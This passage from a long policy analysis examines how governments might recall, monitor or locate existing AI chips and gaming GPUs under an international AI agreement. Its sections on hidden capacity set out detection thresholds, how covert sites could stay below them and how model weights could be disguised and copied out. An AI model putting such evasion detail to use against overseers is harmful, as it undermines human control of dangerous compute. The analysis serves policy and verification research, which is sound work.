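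The compulsory scheme would then cost about $45 billion in total, which several governments together could afford. On 17 November, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, so the scheme would cost about as much as five weeks of Nvidia's sales.

Replacing the cards would be much harder. Manufacturers sell about 60 million graphics chips a year for PCs, so 180 million replacements would take three years of production, with none left for new buyers. Gamers, designers and small laboratories would have to wait, and prices would rise. A government could avoid most of this by recalling only the fastest cards.

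Officials would also have to set prices carefully. Australia's scheme attracted weapons that were already illegal, including 22 aircraft cannon that the Northern Territory bought for A$460,000. If a government paid $400 for any graphics card, people would send in old ones worth $30, and dealers would import more. The government would need to set a price for each model and test that each card worked.

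The benefit would be modest. If owners handed in 60% of all cards, a training run that pooled the rest would take 2.5 times as long. If the compute needed for such a run falls sixfold a year, the slowdown would disappear after about six months, roughly as long as New Zealand took to run its gun buyback. A voluntary scheme with 25% compliance would gain about two months.

### Compensation and searches

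Taking lawful property is expensive in most legal systems because governments must compensate the owners. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could consolidate chips through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation for such takings, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, that this duty covers movable goods as well as land. Australia's constitution similarly requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property.

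A government that bans a product as dangerous may not have to pay its owners. When the United States banned bump stocks, which let a rifle fire faster, owners had to destroy them or hand them in without payment, and federal courts rejected claims for compensation. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2024 because the agency that issued it had exceeded its powers, so a ban on gaming cards would be legally safer if a new law authorized it. Even if courts allowed confiscation without payment, it would be a poor choice for unregistered cards, because the government would depend on owners to come forward.

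Legal limits on searches are a bigger obstacle than the cost of buying the machines. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before they search a home, and to get one they must show a judge probable cause to believe they will find evidence there. A three-year-old sales record would be weak support, since the buyer could have resold the card. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant even to point a heat sensor at a house from the street. The rules for businesses are looser. Courts have allowed inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, and a law could try to put data centres in that class.

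Even if looser rules let police search a million homes a year, finding the 120 million cards left after a compulsory scheme could take more than a century. For most owners, the threat of seizure would work mainly as a deterrent. It would be more useful against somebody who had bought hundreds of cards, because a purchase that large could give police grounds for a warrant.

### Governments that refuse

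Australia's new gun buyback shows how easily a scheme can fail to become national. The federal government offered to split the costs equally with the states and territories and asked them to agree to new gun laws by March 2026. ARR.News' *Gun buyback hits wall as majority of states refuse to sign up* (2026) reports that most declined, some because of the expense. By December only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had joined, though some others ran their own schemes. The prime minister had warned that "gun laws are only as strong as the weakest state". Laws on computers would depend at least as much on the weakest jurisdiction, because a graphics card fits in a suitcase and a model can run in any country.

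The MIRI draft would pressure governments that refuse to cooperate. Countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy AI chips from members. If a member broke the rules, its Executive Council could demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort against a project that threatened to produce superintelligence, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips involved.

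These measures would work best against countries that depend on imported chips and have few of their own. They would be much weaker against the United States or China. Either could veto a council finding against itself. The other could still act alone, but it would be threatening a nuclear power.

A country could also leave the agreement, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention two remedies. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or countries could place important chips in third countries, where other members could confiscate them after a withdrawal.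 Placing chips in third countries would be easier for new data centres than for existing ones.

### Whether a recall of consumer GPUs would be impractical

Aarne and Petrie judge, without working through an example, that it would "likely become impractical to recall existing uncontrolled stocks of consumer GPUs". They are concerned about malicious people who need only a small amount of compute, and conclude that the world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies, aided by AI, to stop them.

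The precedents suggest that a buyback or recall would miss many machines. Samsung's 96% return rate is about the best a government could hope for, and it would still leave millions of gaming cards uncollected. The people who kept theirs would include anyone planning to misuse one. New Zealand accounted for 95% of its recorded guns only because it had a list of them, and no such list exists for graphics cards.

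Their judgment is too broad if the aim is to make large clusters of gaming cards harder to assemble. Governments could afford a recall limited to the fastest 3 million. These cards are mostly recent, some buyers have registered them for a warranty, and each costs enough that a fair price would tempt many owners to sell. If 60% were handed in, a secret buyer who wanted 10,000 would have to find them among the remaining 1.2 million, while the government was also bidding. That would slow the buyer and make large purchases more conspicuous, though it wouldn't stop a state that had stocked up earlier.

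A recall would be much more practical if sellers began recording who buys the fastest cards. Aarne and Petrie make a similar case for registering data-centre chips. They favour a low threshold because a registry costs little and makes it far easier to extend oversight later if the chips prove more dangerous than expected. They don't apply this reasoning to gaming cards, but it also holds for one with a third of an H100's speed. Shops could keep the records and release them only under a court order or after a legislature had approved a recall, which would answer part of the privacy objection. The records would not include cards already sold, and they would gradually become less accurate as cards were resold.

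## Finding the machines that remain outside

Some working machines will stay outside oversight no matter how a government raises coverage. These would include accelerators that their owners never declared and gaming cards that nobody handed in. An overseer would have to estimate how many such machines exist and search for the most dangerous ones. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) want such a search to be very likely to detect a violation, and to do so before the country gains a meaningful advantage from it.

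### Estimating what a search has missed

The registry check described earlier gives the number of missing chips but not their location, and it depends on accurate production records. An overseer would therefore want a second estimate based on different evidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, for example, tries to count every chip that China has obtained by any route, while a companion article works backwards from the computing power needed to train and run China's models. If the companion article's estimate were much higher than the count, the count would most likely have missed some chips.

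Two searches for sites can check each other in a similar way. Suppose company records lead inspectors to A sites, electricity records lead them to B sites, and C sites are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the total number of sites is about

N = A × B / C

With 900 sites on the first list, 500 on the second and 450 on both, the estimated total is about 1,000. The two lists together contain 950 different sites, so about 50 remain to be found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Unlike fish, however, sites may be hidden deliberately, and a hidden site will probably be missing from both lists. The true number left to find would then be higher than 50, and this method can't be used to estimate how much higher.

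### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the overseer's work into three problems. Escape from control happens when somebody uses chips at a monitored site for banned work. Uncontrolled acquisition happens when new chips go to an unmonitored site. Hidden capacity consists of existing chips at undeclared sites.

As dangerous AI needs less compute, they expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the monitoring of known sites or the tracking of new chips. At a monitored site, inspectors watch every chip, so a small violation isn't much harder to catch than a large one. As a last resort, they can cut the power to the whole building. New chips come from a few factories, and governments could halt production if tracking broke down. In both cases, inspectors know that the chips exist. To find hidden capacity, they have to distinguish an undeclared site from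 ordinary buildings, which is harder for smaller sites because they have weaker outward signs and resemble more buildings.

Control of new chips would eventually weaken too, because a small, secret factory might be able to make simpler chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a factory would still be easier to find than the hidden clusters that mattered by then. As long as control of new chips works, the hidden stock can't grow after an agreement begins, and it shrinks as chips fail. With an average life of 5.5 years and a constant failure rate, half the hidden chips would fail in just under four years.

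### What a data centre looks like from outside

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and has to remove as much heat. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out in a satellite image.

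A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the smaller air conditioners common on commercial buildings. Of the about 6 million commercial buildings in the United States, roughly 180,000 have central chillers and 2.5 million (43%) have air conditioners of the smaller type.

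| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Time to do 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for an equivalent run in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 4 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | 3 years | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air conditioners | 32 years | 11 months |

The times use Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumptions about speed, and the last column assumes that the compute requirement falls sixfold a year. Inspectors would have about four months to find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents before it finished a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A site with about 3,200 H100s could finish the same run in a year, and it is already too small for satellites to detect reliably.

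The 10-megawatt limit comes from a program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. In Clymer's test, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate, because a program that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. If a program wrongly flagged one in 1,000 American commercial buildings, inspectors would also have 6,000 false alarms to check.

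Electricity records might expose a site that looks ordinary from above. A steady 10-megawatt load is obvious to the power company, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A load of 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among those of millions of businesses. Sensors can also detect vibration and noise from cooling equipment, but only from nearby, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

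Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents relies on a single public analysis. That analysis shows that sites of this size can be detected, but it doesn't show that smaller ones are undetectable, and intelligence agencies may do better. But owners can hide many of a site's outward signs. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be hard to conceal. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which could stop inspectors before technical limits do.

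404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI also expects its public search to miss some obscure sites. It says the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI compute.

### Plan A's 98.5%

Plan A is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, which makes them hard to hide. Inspectors would find most of the rest through customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and other companies.

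The remaining 1.5% is still a lot of computing power. It amounts to about 300,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, enough for more than 90 simultaneous year-long runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The same share of today's total of roughly 40 million is 600,000. Plan A assumes a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029, the year of the deal in its scenario, and 1.5% of that is 3 million.

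The plan's supplement on covert projects also estimates how much AI compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it started preparing a year before the deal. Assuming that both the Chinese project and the American enforcement were competent, the 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. If the world total is 200 million H100-equivalents, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million.

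Astral Codex Ten also describes the goal as locating 98.5% of China's chips, a much stricter standard than 98.5% of the world's. Based on the ownership and customs figures given earlier, China has roughly 5.5% to 10% of the world's AI compute, so a diversion of 1.4% of the world total would be between a seventh and a quarter of China's stock. The diversion estimate is compatible with locating 98.5% of the world's chips, but most of its range is incompatible with locating 98.5% of China's.

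AI 2040 tolerates some hidden chips because it estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, writes that their best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes such an explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 1/200 of the roughly 100 million doing AI research worldwide. If the same rule holds over such a wide range, the secret project would be about 60 times slower, and an explosion that would otherwise take three months would take 15 years. At the low end of the interval, 3.5, it would take four and a half years.

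The estimate of a decade of safety therefore depends heavily on a guess. Larsen acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The argument also applies only to a race towards superintelligence. A secret group trying to train one model that could help with a biological weapon would need far less compute and might finish much sooner.

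### What chip smuggling suggests

Export controls provide some evidence of how many chips can escape a government that is trying to control them. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock at the time. The low end is about 1.4%, the same as the top of Plan A's interval for diversion.

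The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A. The United States was trying to stop smuggling without China's cooperation, and many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary data centres that inspectors could visit under an agreement. But the 98.5% estimate relies on customer records, and smuggling makes those records wrong. An overseer would need to work out where the chips went after the recorded sale.

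Researchers have done some of this using public sources. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, combines Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify several likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Researchers at CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' descriptions of their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

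These methods work because smugglers have to ship goods and find customers. The methods would reveal much less about chips that had already reached a hidden site and stayed there.

### Informants

People who work at a hidden site may report it, and five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include whistleblower protections. Whistleblowing is most useful against large projects. Hiding 300,000 H100-equivalents in sites of 1,000 each would take 300 sites. If 20 people knew about each site, and each person had a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, inspectors could expect six reports a year, with about a one-in-400 chance of receiving none.

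At the same rate, a single site known to five people would produce one report every 200 years. These rates are invented, and a large reward or a safe way to leave the country might raise them. But splitting a project among many small sites to avoid satellites also means more people know about it, which partly makes up for the weakness of physical detection. A person using a computer alone at home may not have told anyone.

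### Single home computers

A gaming PC uses less power than a small electric heater, whatever it is running, so neither a satellite nor a power company could pick out one that was running an AI model.

Owners often resell graphics cards, so sales records are more useful for finding large buyers than for finding individual machines. A shop or payment company could notice somebody buying 200 cards, even over several months.

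Internet providers could help find pooled training. A PC that uploads 100 megabits a second around the clock sends about a terabyte a day, far more than most households do. A provider can measure this without reading the data. Some of the homes it flagged would be backing up files or streaming video, so an investigator would have to look for many homes exchanging data in the same pattern. Running a finished model offline creates no traffic after the original download, and a 25 GB model is smaller than many video games.

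Random inspections wouldn't rule out large numbers of dangerous machines either. Suppose inspectors searched 3,000 randomly chosen gaming PCs and found no dangerous model. They could then be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 gaming PCs had one. With 300 million gaming cards in use, up to 300,000 machines could still have one. To lower that limit to 100, inspectors would have to search about 9 million homes and find nothing.

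Police usually identify a suspect first and find the computer later. A person who wants to make a pathogen needs materials and equipment as well as advice, and a supplier might report a strange order. Police could then get a warrant and search the person's computer. This spares other users from monitoring, but it works only if the suspect does something noticeable before causing harm, and a hacker may not do so until the attack begins.

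### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 China tried to suppress Bitcoin mining, a kind of computing that was spread across many sites. Miners run specialised computers that compete to add entries to the currency's public record, and the winners receive new bitcoins. That May, a cabinet committee called for a crackdown. Several provinces closed large mines within weeks, and in September the central bank and other national agencies issued formal notices against mining and trading.

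The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of bitcoin mining from the internet addresses of miners in pools, which combine many miners' efforts and divide the rewards. Its data cover only some pools.

| Month | China's estimated share of world bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
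| January 2022 | 21% |

The reported zero was almost certainly wrong, because miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers concluded that many miners had kept working in secret and had made their connections appear to come from other countries. An overseer who trusted the reported locations in July 2021 would have thought the ban had succeeded completely.

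The world's total mining speed was slightly higher in January 2022 than in May 2021, so these shares imply that mining in China fell by a little under half. Bitcoin mining used roughly 14 gigawatts worldwide in early 2022, so China's remaining miners used about 3 gigawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion implies that 300,000 hidden H100-equivalents would need about a tenth as much power.

Chinese officials found some small cryptocurrency mining operations. Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for reports of illegal mining. In Jiangsu province, the communications regulator identified about 4,500 internet addresses that miners were using and traced around a fifth of them to public institutions. The regulator could find these addresses partly because mining computers have to keep contacting a mining pool.

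Many other miners moved abroad. By the Cambridge estimates, the American share of world mining rose from 17% in April 2021 to 35% in August, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8% to 18%. Mining also recovered in China. Reuters, citing the data company Hashrate Index, reported in November 2025 that China's share was back up to 14%. Mining worldwide had grown about sevenfold since the ban, so miners in China were doing roughly twice as many calculations a second as before it.

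Governments that feared a catastrophe might search harder than China did for cryptocurrency miners. The Chinese government was worried mainly about financial risk and energy use, and some local officials and power companies had reasons to tolerate miners who bought surplus electricity. Miners also had a strong financial motive to continue, which most owners of gaming cards would not have. Provinces closed the largest mines quickly, which suggests that a determined state can deal with big sites fast.

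The mining ban, though, probably overstates how easy it would be to find home computers. A miner earns money only by staying connected and using a lot of electricity. Someone running a downloaded model on one gaming PC does neither, so the methods used to find miners in Jiangsu would not find that person.

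## Comparing the dates and choosing what to do first

Every way of covering old machines takes time, and the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling in the meantime. The upper half of the table shows when three dangers could arrive, counting from December 2026. The lower half shows when different measures could reach 90%, 99% and 99.9% coverage. The year before each slash is for a government that starts now, and the year after it is for one that starts five years later.

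| Danger | Slow progress | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training on a few million home devices | late 2031 | late 2029 | early 2028 |
| Training on sixteen H100s for a year | late 2031 | late 2029 | early 2028 |
| One gaming GPU running a released model | spring 2029 | spring 2028 | spring 2027 |
| *Measure (start now / in five years)* | *90% coverage* | *99%* | *99.9%* |
| Gaming cards: replacement alone | 2036 / 2041 | 2040 / 2045 | 2043 / 2048 |
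| Gaming cards: software update alone | never | never | never |
| Gaming cards: compulsory recall alone | never | never | never |
| Gaming cards: all three | 2031 / 2036 | 2037 / 2042 | 2040 / 2045 |
| Accelerators: replacement alone | 2039 / 2044 | 2043 / 2048 | 2046 / 2051 |
| Accelerators: retrofit alone | 2028 / 2033 | never | never |
| Accelerators: moving to monitored sites alone | 2028 / 2033 | never | never |
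| Accelerators: all three | 2028 / 2033 | 2030 / 2035 | 2037 / 2042 |

The training dates assume that the compute required falls by a factor of 3, 6 or 60 each year, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP. They mark when a training run could begin, so the finished model might arrive up to a year later. The dates for a released model assume that models small enough to run on a gaming card lag Anthropic's Mythos Preview by three, two or one years.

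Coverage is the share of the original machines that are monitored or no longer work. For gaming cards, the dates assume that manufacturers need three years to redesign new cards, that old cards retire faster as they age, that an update reaches two thirds of them and that a recall collects 60%. They also assume that owners who refuse the update are no more likely than others to refuse the recall, in which case the two measures together miss 13% of cards. Many people would refuse both, so these dates are optimistic. For accelerators, the combined dates assume that governments control new chips from the first day and never find 1.5% of the old ones, which count as covered only once they wear out.

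No measure would take effect in time to stop someone from running a dangerous model on a single gaming card. All three together would cover 90% of cards in 2031, at least two years after a released model could run on one, and 90% would be far too low anyway. That coverage would be more useful against pooled training. It would be reached a few months before pooled training becomes dangerous if the compute it requires falls threefold a year, but more than a year after if it falls sixfold. PCs would take a year or two longer than gaming cards to reach 90%, and phones a year or two less.

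The outlook is much better for accelerators, because governments could monitor nine tenths of them by late 2028. That is a year before sixteen H100s become enough at the sixfold rate, and three years before at the threefold rate. Once sixteen are enough, even very high coverage gives little protection. If 1% of today's 40 million H100-equivalents were unmonitored, they would make 25,000 clusters of sixteen, and 0.1% would make 2,500. Covering accelerators is most useful while a secret project still needs hundreds or thousands of hidden chips.

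Scott Alexander accepts a similar limit in Astral Codex Ten's introduction to Plan A. He writes that once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He wants the plan to achieve its aims before then, which he treats as decades away. A well-funded university laboratory owns about sixteen H100s, so at the measured rates that point would come between 2028 and 2031. The deal in Plan A's scenario starts in 2029, so the plan depends on greatly slowing algorithmic progress soon.

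### Which assumption matters most

Starting five years late matters more than whether algorithmic progress is slow or fast. The delay pushes every coverage date back by five years, while raising the rate of progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year brings the training dates forward by about three and a half. A government that starts now could cover 90% of accelerators before sixteen H100s become enough for training at the two slower rates of progress, but one that starts in late 2031 would be too late at all three rates.

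How quickly old machines wear out has a larger effect on the dates, but it doesn't change any decision. If gaming cards retire at a constant rate, replacement reaches 99% in about 2053 instead of 2040, and both dates are too late.

The most important assumption is that the requirement will fall at least as fast as the slowest of the three rates. The waiting time is proportional to 1/ln(r), where r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year, so it grows quickly as r approaches 1.

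| Yearly fall in the requirement | Sixteen H100s can train the model | One gaming GPU can train it |
|---|---|---|
| 60× | early 2028 | 2029 |
| 6× | late 2029 | 2032 |
| 3× | late 2031 | 2036 |
| 1.9× | 2035 | 2043 |
| 1.5× | 2040 | 2052 |

Slowing the fall from threefold to 1.9-fold would gain as much time as slowing it from sixtyfold to threefold. If the fall slowed to 1.5-fold, the combined measures would cover 99% of gaming cards before pooled training became a danger. None of this would delay the use of models that developers have already trained.

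The 1.9-fold rate comes from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which discusses a 2025 paper on the sources of past gains in algorithmic efficiency. The paper estimates that between 2017 and 2025, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss 21,400-fold for training runs that grew over that period. For runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was only 155-fold, so the compute needed halved about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer. Without another change of that size, progress in small runs could be much slower still.

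### Acting before losses become permanent

Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to undo. Five are almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, a new and more efficient type of AI, the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of models that can survive and copy themselves without human help. Six would be difficult to reverse, including losing track of existing chips and learning to train models across many sites. The other four, such as a state's refusal to accept inspectors, are reversible.

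Some of these losses make others worse. If governments lose track of existing chips, every later saving in compute becomes more dangerous, because people can use it on more unmonitored hardware. States may also stockpile chips if they expect a ban, or refuse to declare the ones in military data centres.

Barnett argues that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers can't be sure before training a model what it will be able to do. A government that waits for clear evidence might get it only after the chance to act has gone. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, with measures that cost relatively little today.

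Without the condition about cost, the argument could justify almost any precaution. Most of Barnett's recommendations meet it. Governments would look for stockpiles, require new AI chips to report their location, keep chip production concentrated and make developers report what their models can do. They would also discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. Small laboratories would lose some independence, but inspectors would not later have to search for thousands of scattered small clusters. None of these measures requires monitoring home computers.

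Delay also increases the number of chips that inspectors would miss. If accelerator capacity doubled each year, which is slower than its recent growth, the world would have about 1.3 billion H100-equivalents after five years. If inspectors missed 1.5% of them, 19 million would remain hidden, almost as many as existed in total at the end of 2025.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish preparing for a halt from ordering one. They propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work if governments later decide to. People who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary could still support this as a precaution. But having inspectors already in place makes a halt easier to order, so opponents of a halt have some reason to resist the preparations too.

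The same question has come up in the debate over "pacing" AI. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, reports that employees of AI companies recently signed an open letter asking governments to pace frontier development. A report from the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, supports some preparation now despite substantial uncertainty, partly because disruption from AI could provoke a backlash and poorly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. It also warns against slowing AI lightly, because that would delay the benefits of more advanced systems.

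### Whether compute caps would slow research

Researchers need compute for experiments, so a cap on compute might slow algorithmic progress as well as training. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, July 2025) examines how much difference caps would have made in the past. It covers 36 pretraining improvements used in DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3. Where the paper that introduced an improvement gave enough detail, Barnett added up the operations in its experiments and calculated the speed of the hardware.

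About half of the improvements would still have been possible if governments had limited researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or to eight H100s. The experiments behind the original Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight older GPUs. One of today's fast gaming cards could do that many operations in under five days.

Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a model to check the result. Some still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A cap on total operations would not have stopped this work, but a cap on cluster size could have.

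Caps may have more effect in future. Among improvements that took a significant number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper computing doesn't explain the growth. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical improvement will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, far more than the sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

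The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They leave out failed experiments, most later tests on bigger models and all the private work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the real research probably used much more compute. They also exclude improvements made after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains. But scientists with less compute would plan smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, so the same research could have been done with less. The study is good evidence that caps alone wouldn't stop algorithmic progress, but a government can't use it to work out how many years a cap would gain.

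Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, are more hopeful about the indirect effect. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows that progress too. The model excludes the possibility of AI continuing to improve itself through software alone. That omission matters more now that METR thinks AI probably drove much of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

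### Restricting research or publishing it

Compute caps leave so much research possible that the MIRI draft would also restrict research. Barnett expects governments to need some research restrictions if they want to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so other countries might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. Monitoring researchers would work much less well if AI systems could do the research.

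A large share of past compute savings appeared only in large training runs. Forethought concludes that if governments cap the size of runs, those savings will mostly disappear, making a research ban less necessary than the MIRI draft assumes. It also concludes that if runs keep growing, a ban will be less effective, because improvements that depend on scale become too obvious to miss. For example, even a badly built Transformer would now beat the older design it replaced by a wide margin. Plan A would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while trying to slow algorithmic progress, so it would rely on research restrictions under the conditions where they are likely to work worst.

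That seems right for pretraining, but Forethought acknowledges that the evidence on reinforcement learning is much weaker. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* also finds that some advances depend on scale more than others. It reports a 10- to 50-fold gain from the Transformer at large scale, but no gain in training from another well-known design change. A cap therefore protects well if the next important method resembles the Transformer, but poorly if it is the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects.

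Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to secrecy. Under its "total research transparency," the public could see nearly all of frontier developers' code, algorithms and experiments as soon as they existed. Only model weights, much of the training data and a few other details would stay secret. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that outside experts could then check companies' safety claims, and that companies would have less reason to race for new methods they couldn't keep secret. It treats bad regulation as a bigger concern than covert projects. It acknowledges that publication could discourage companies from running tests that might make them look bad, and that leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose it.

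Publication would also help people with uncovered machines. Plan A gives a very rough guess that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, 47% if auditors released only edited reports, and 14% if researchers stayed inside sealed sites. Suppose the requirement falls sixfold a year at the frontier and outsiders get only the leaked share of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. Sixteen H100s would then become enough after 4.4 years under full publication, 6.3 years with edited reports, and 21 years with sealed sites. Regulators would slow the frontier under Plan A, so the real dates would be later.

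Sealed sites look far better on those figures, but according to the plan, that level of secrecy would be incredibly difficult to achieve. Researchers can remember an algorithm, so nobody could be allowed to leave. A more realistic choice is between publication and edited reports, and publication loses about two years by comparison. Whether public scrutiny is worth losing that time depends on how much it improves regulation, which nobody has measured.

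Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement pressed for stricter rules. One pointed out that the United States has restricted publications on military radar and nuclear weapons for decades, and that Google gave away the Transformer by publishing it. This reader wanted to limit advanced AI knowledge to people with a security clearance and have Chinese and American researchers work in each other's laboratories. Another asked how that deal could survive the discovery of a very efficient algorithm, since both governments would know it and each could use it in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that such restrictions would have benefits but would damage public understanding of the risks. He was open to them if they gained enough political support.

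The discussion also weakened one argument for publishing. A podcast host had suggested that because researchers like to publish, openness might attract talent and speed up progress. A commenter reported that co-author Romeo Dean found this persuasive and agreed that most of any slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. But one critic doubted that regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. The critic imagined an Indian company quietly improving its model through better training data, and rivals copying the method before any government had agreed on what had happened.

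The same critic proposed destroying many existing AI chips and the factories and machines that make new ones. If the deal later collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced models again might take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo thought the idea could be as good as Plan A or better, but noted that a hidden project with 100,000 GPUs would matter more in a world with few other chips. The proposal would also make new phones and computers scarce, which few governments would accept before a disaster.

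### Stopping dangerous models before they exist

Decisions about training and releasing models affect misuse on a single home computer more than anything a government could do to the computers themselves. A few companies decide whether to release a model, while hundreds of millions of people own a graphics card that might run a small version of it. If a company holds back a dangerous model for a year, and nobody steals it or releases an equivalent, the danger from home computers is delayed by a year.

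Barnett goes further and argues for preventing anyone from training such a model. Once it exists, its developer can't prove to other governments that every copy is gone. Training already creates many copies, because the developer spreads the weights across thousands of chips and regularly saves them. A spy or an employee could have copied the weights before inspectors arrived, and the developer could have kept a secret copy. Attackers may even be able to recover parts of a model from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power use. Even if the developer promised to delete the model, other countries would therefore still have to monitor every cluster able to run it.

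Model weights are hard to protect even when the data leaving a site is limited. Plan A suggests letting about one megabyte a second out of its research sites. At that speed, a thief could copy out a one-terabyte model in less than 12 days. The public would receive a copy of all outgoing data, so the thief would have to disguise the model, but the limit alone gives little protection until models are much larger.

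It is already too late to prevent models such as Mythos Preview. Governments could still restrict the release of similar models, but open-weight developers may catch up within a year, so a rule that only American companies followed would gain little time. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would cover more developers, but it would also deprive people of AI that no company can withdraw or secretly change. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* credits open-weight models with supporting innovation and preventing concentrations of power, and concludes that they require strong defences against misuse.

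A narrower rule would require developers to test a model before releasing its weights, and to withhold only models that gave substantial help with weapons or major cyberattacks. Choosing the tests is difficult. Barnett warns that current benchmarks often miss important abilities and that researchers can't yet translate scores into levels of risk. A mistake would also be permanent, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Releasing the model first through a monitored service, where the developer can still restrict access, would at least give people time to find problems before the weights are released.

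### Using the time to build private hardware

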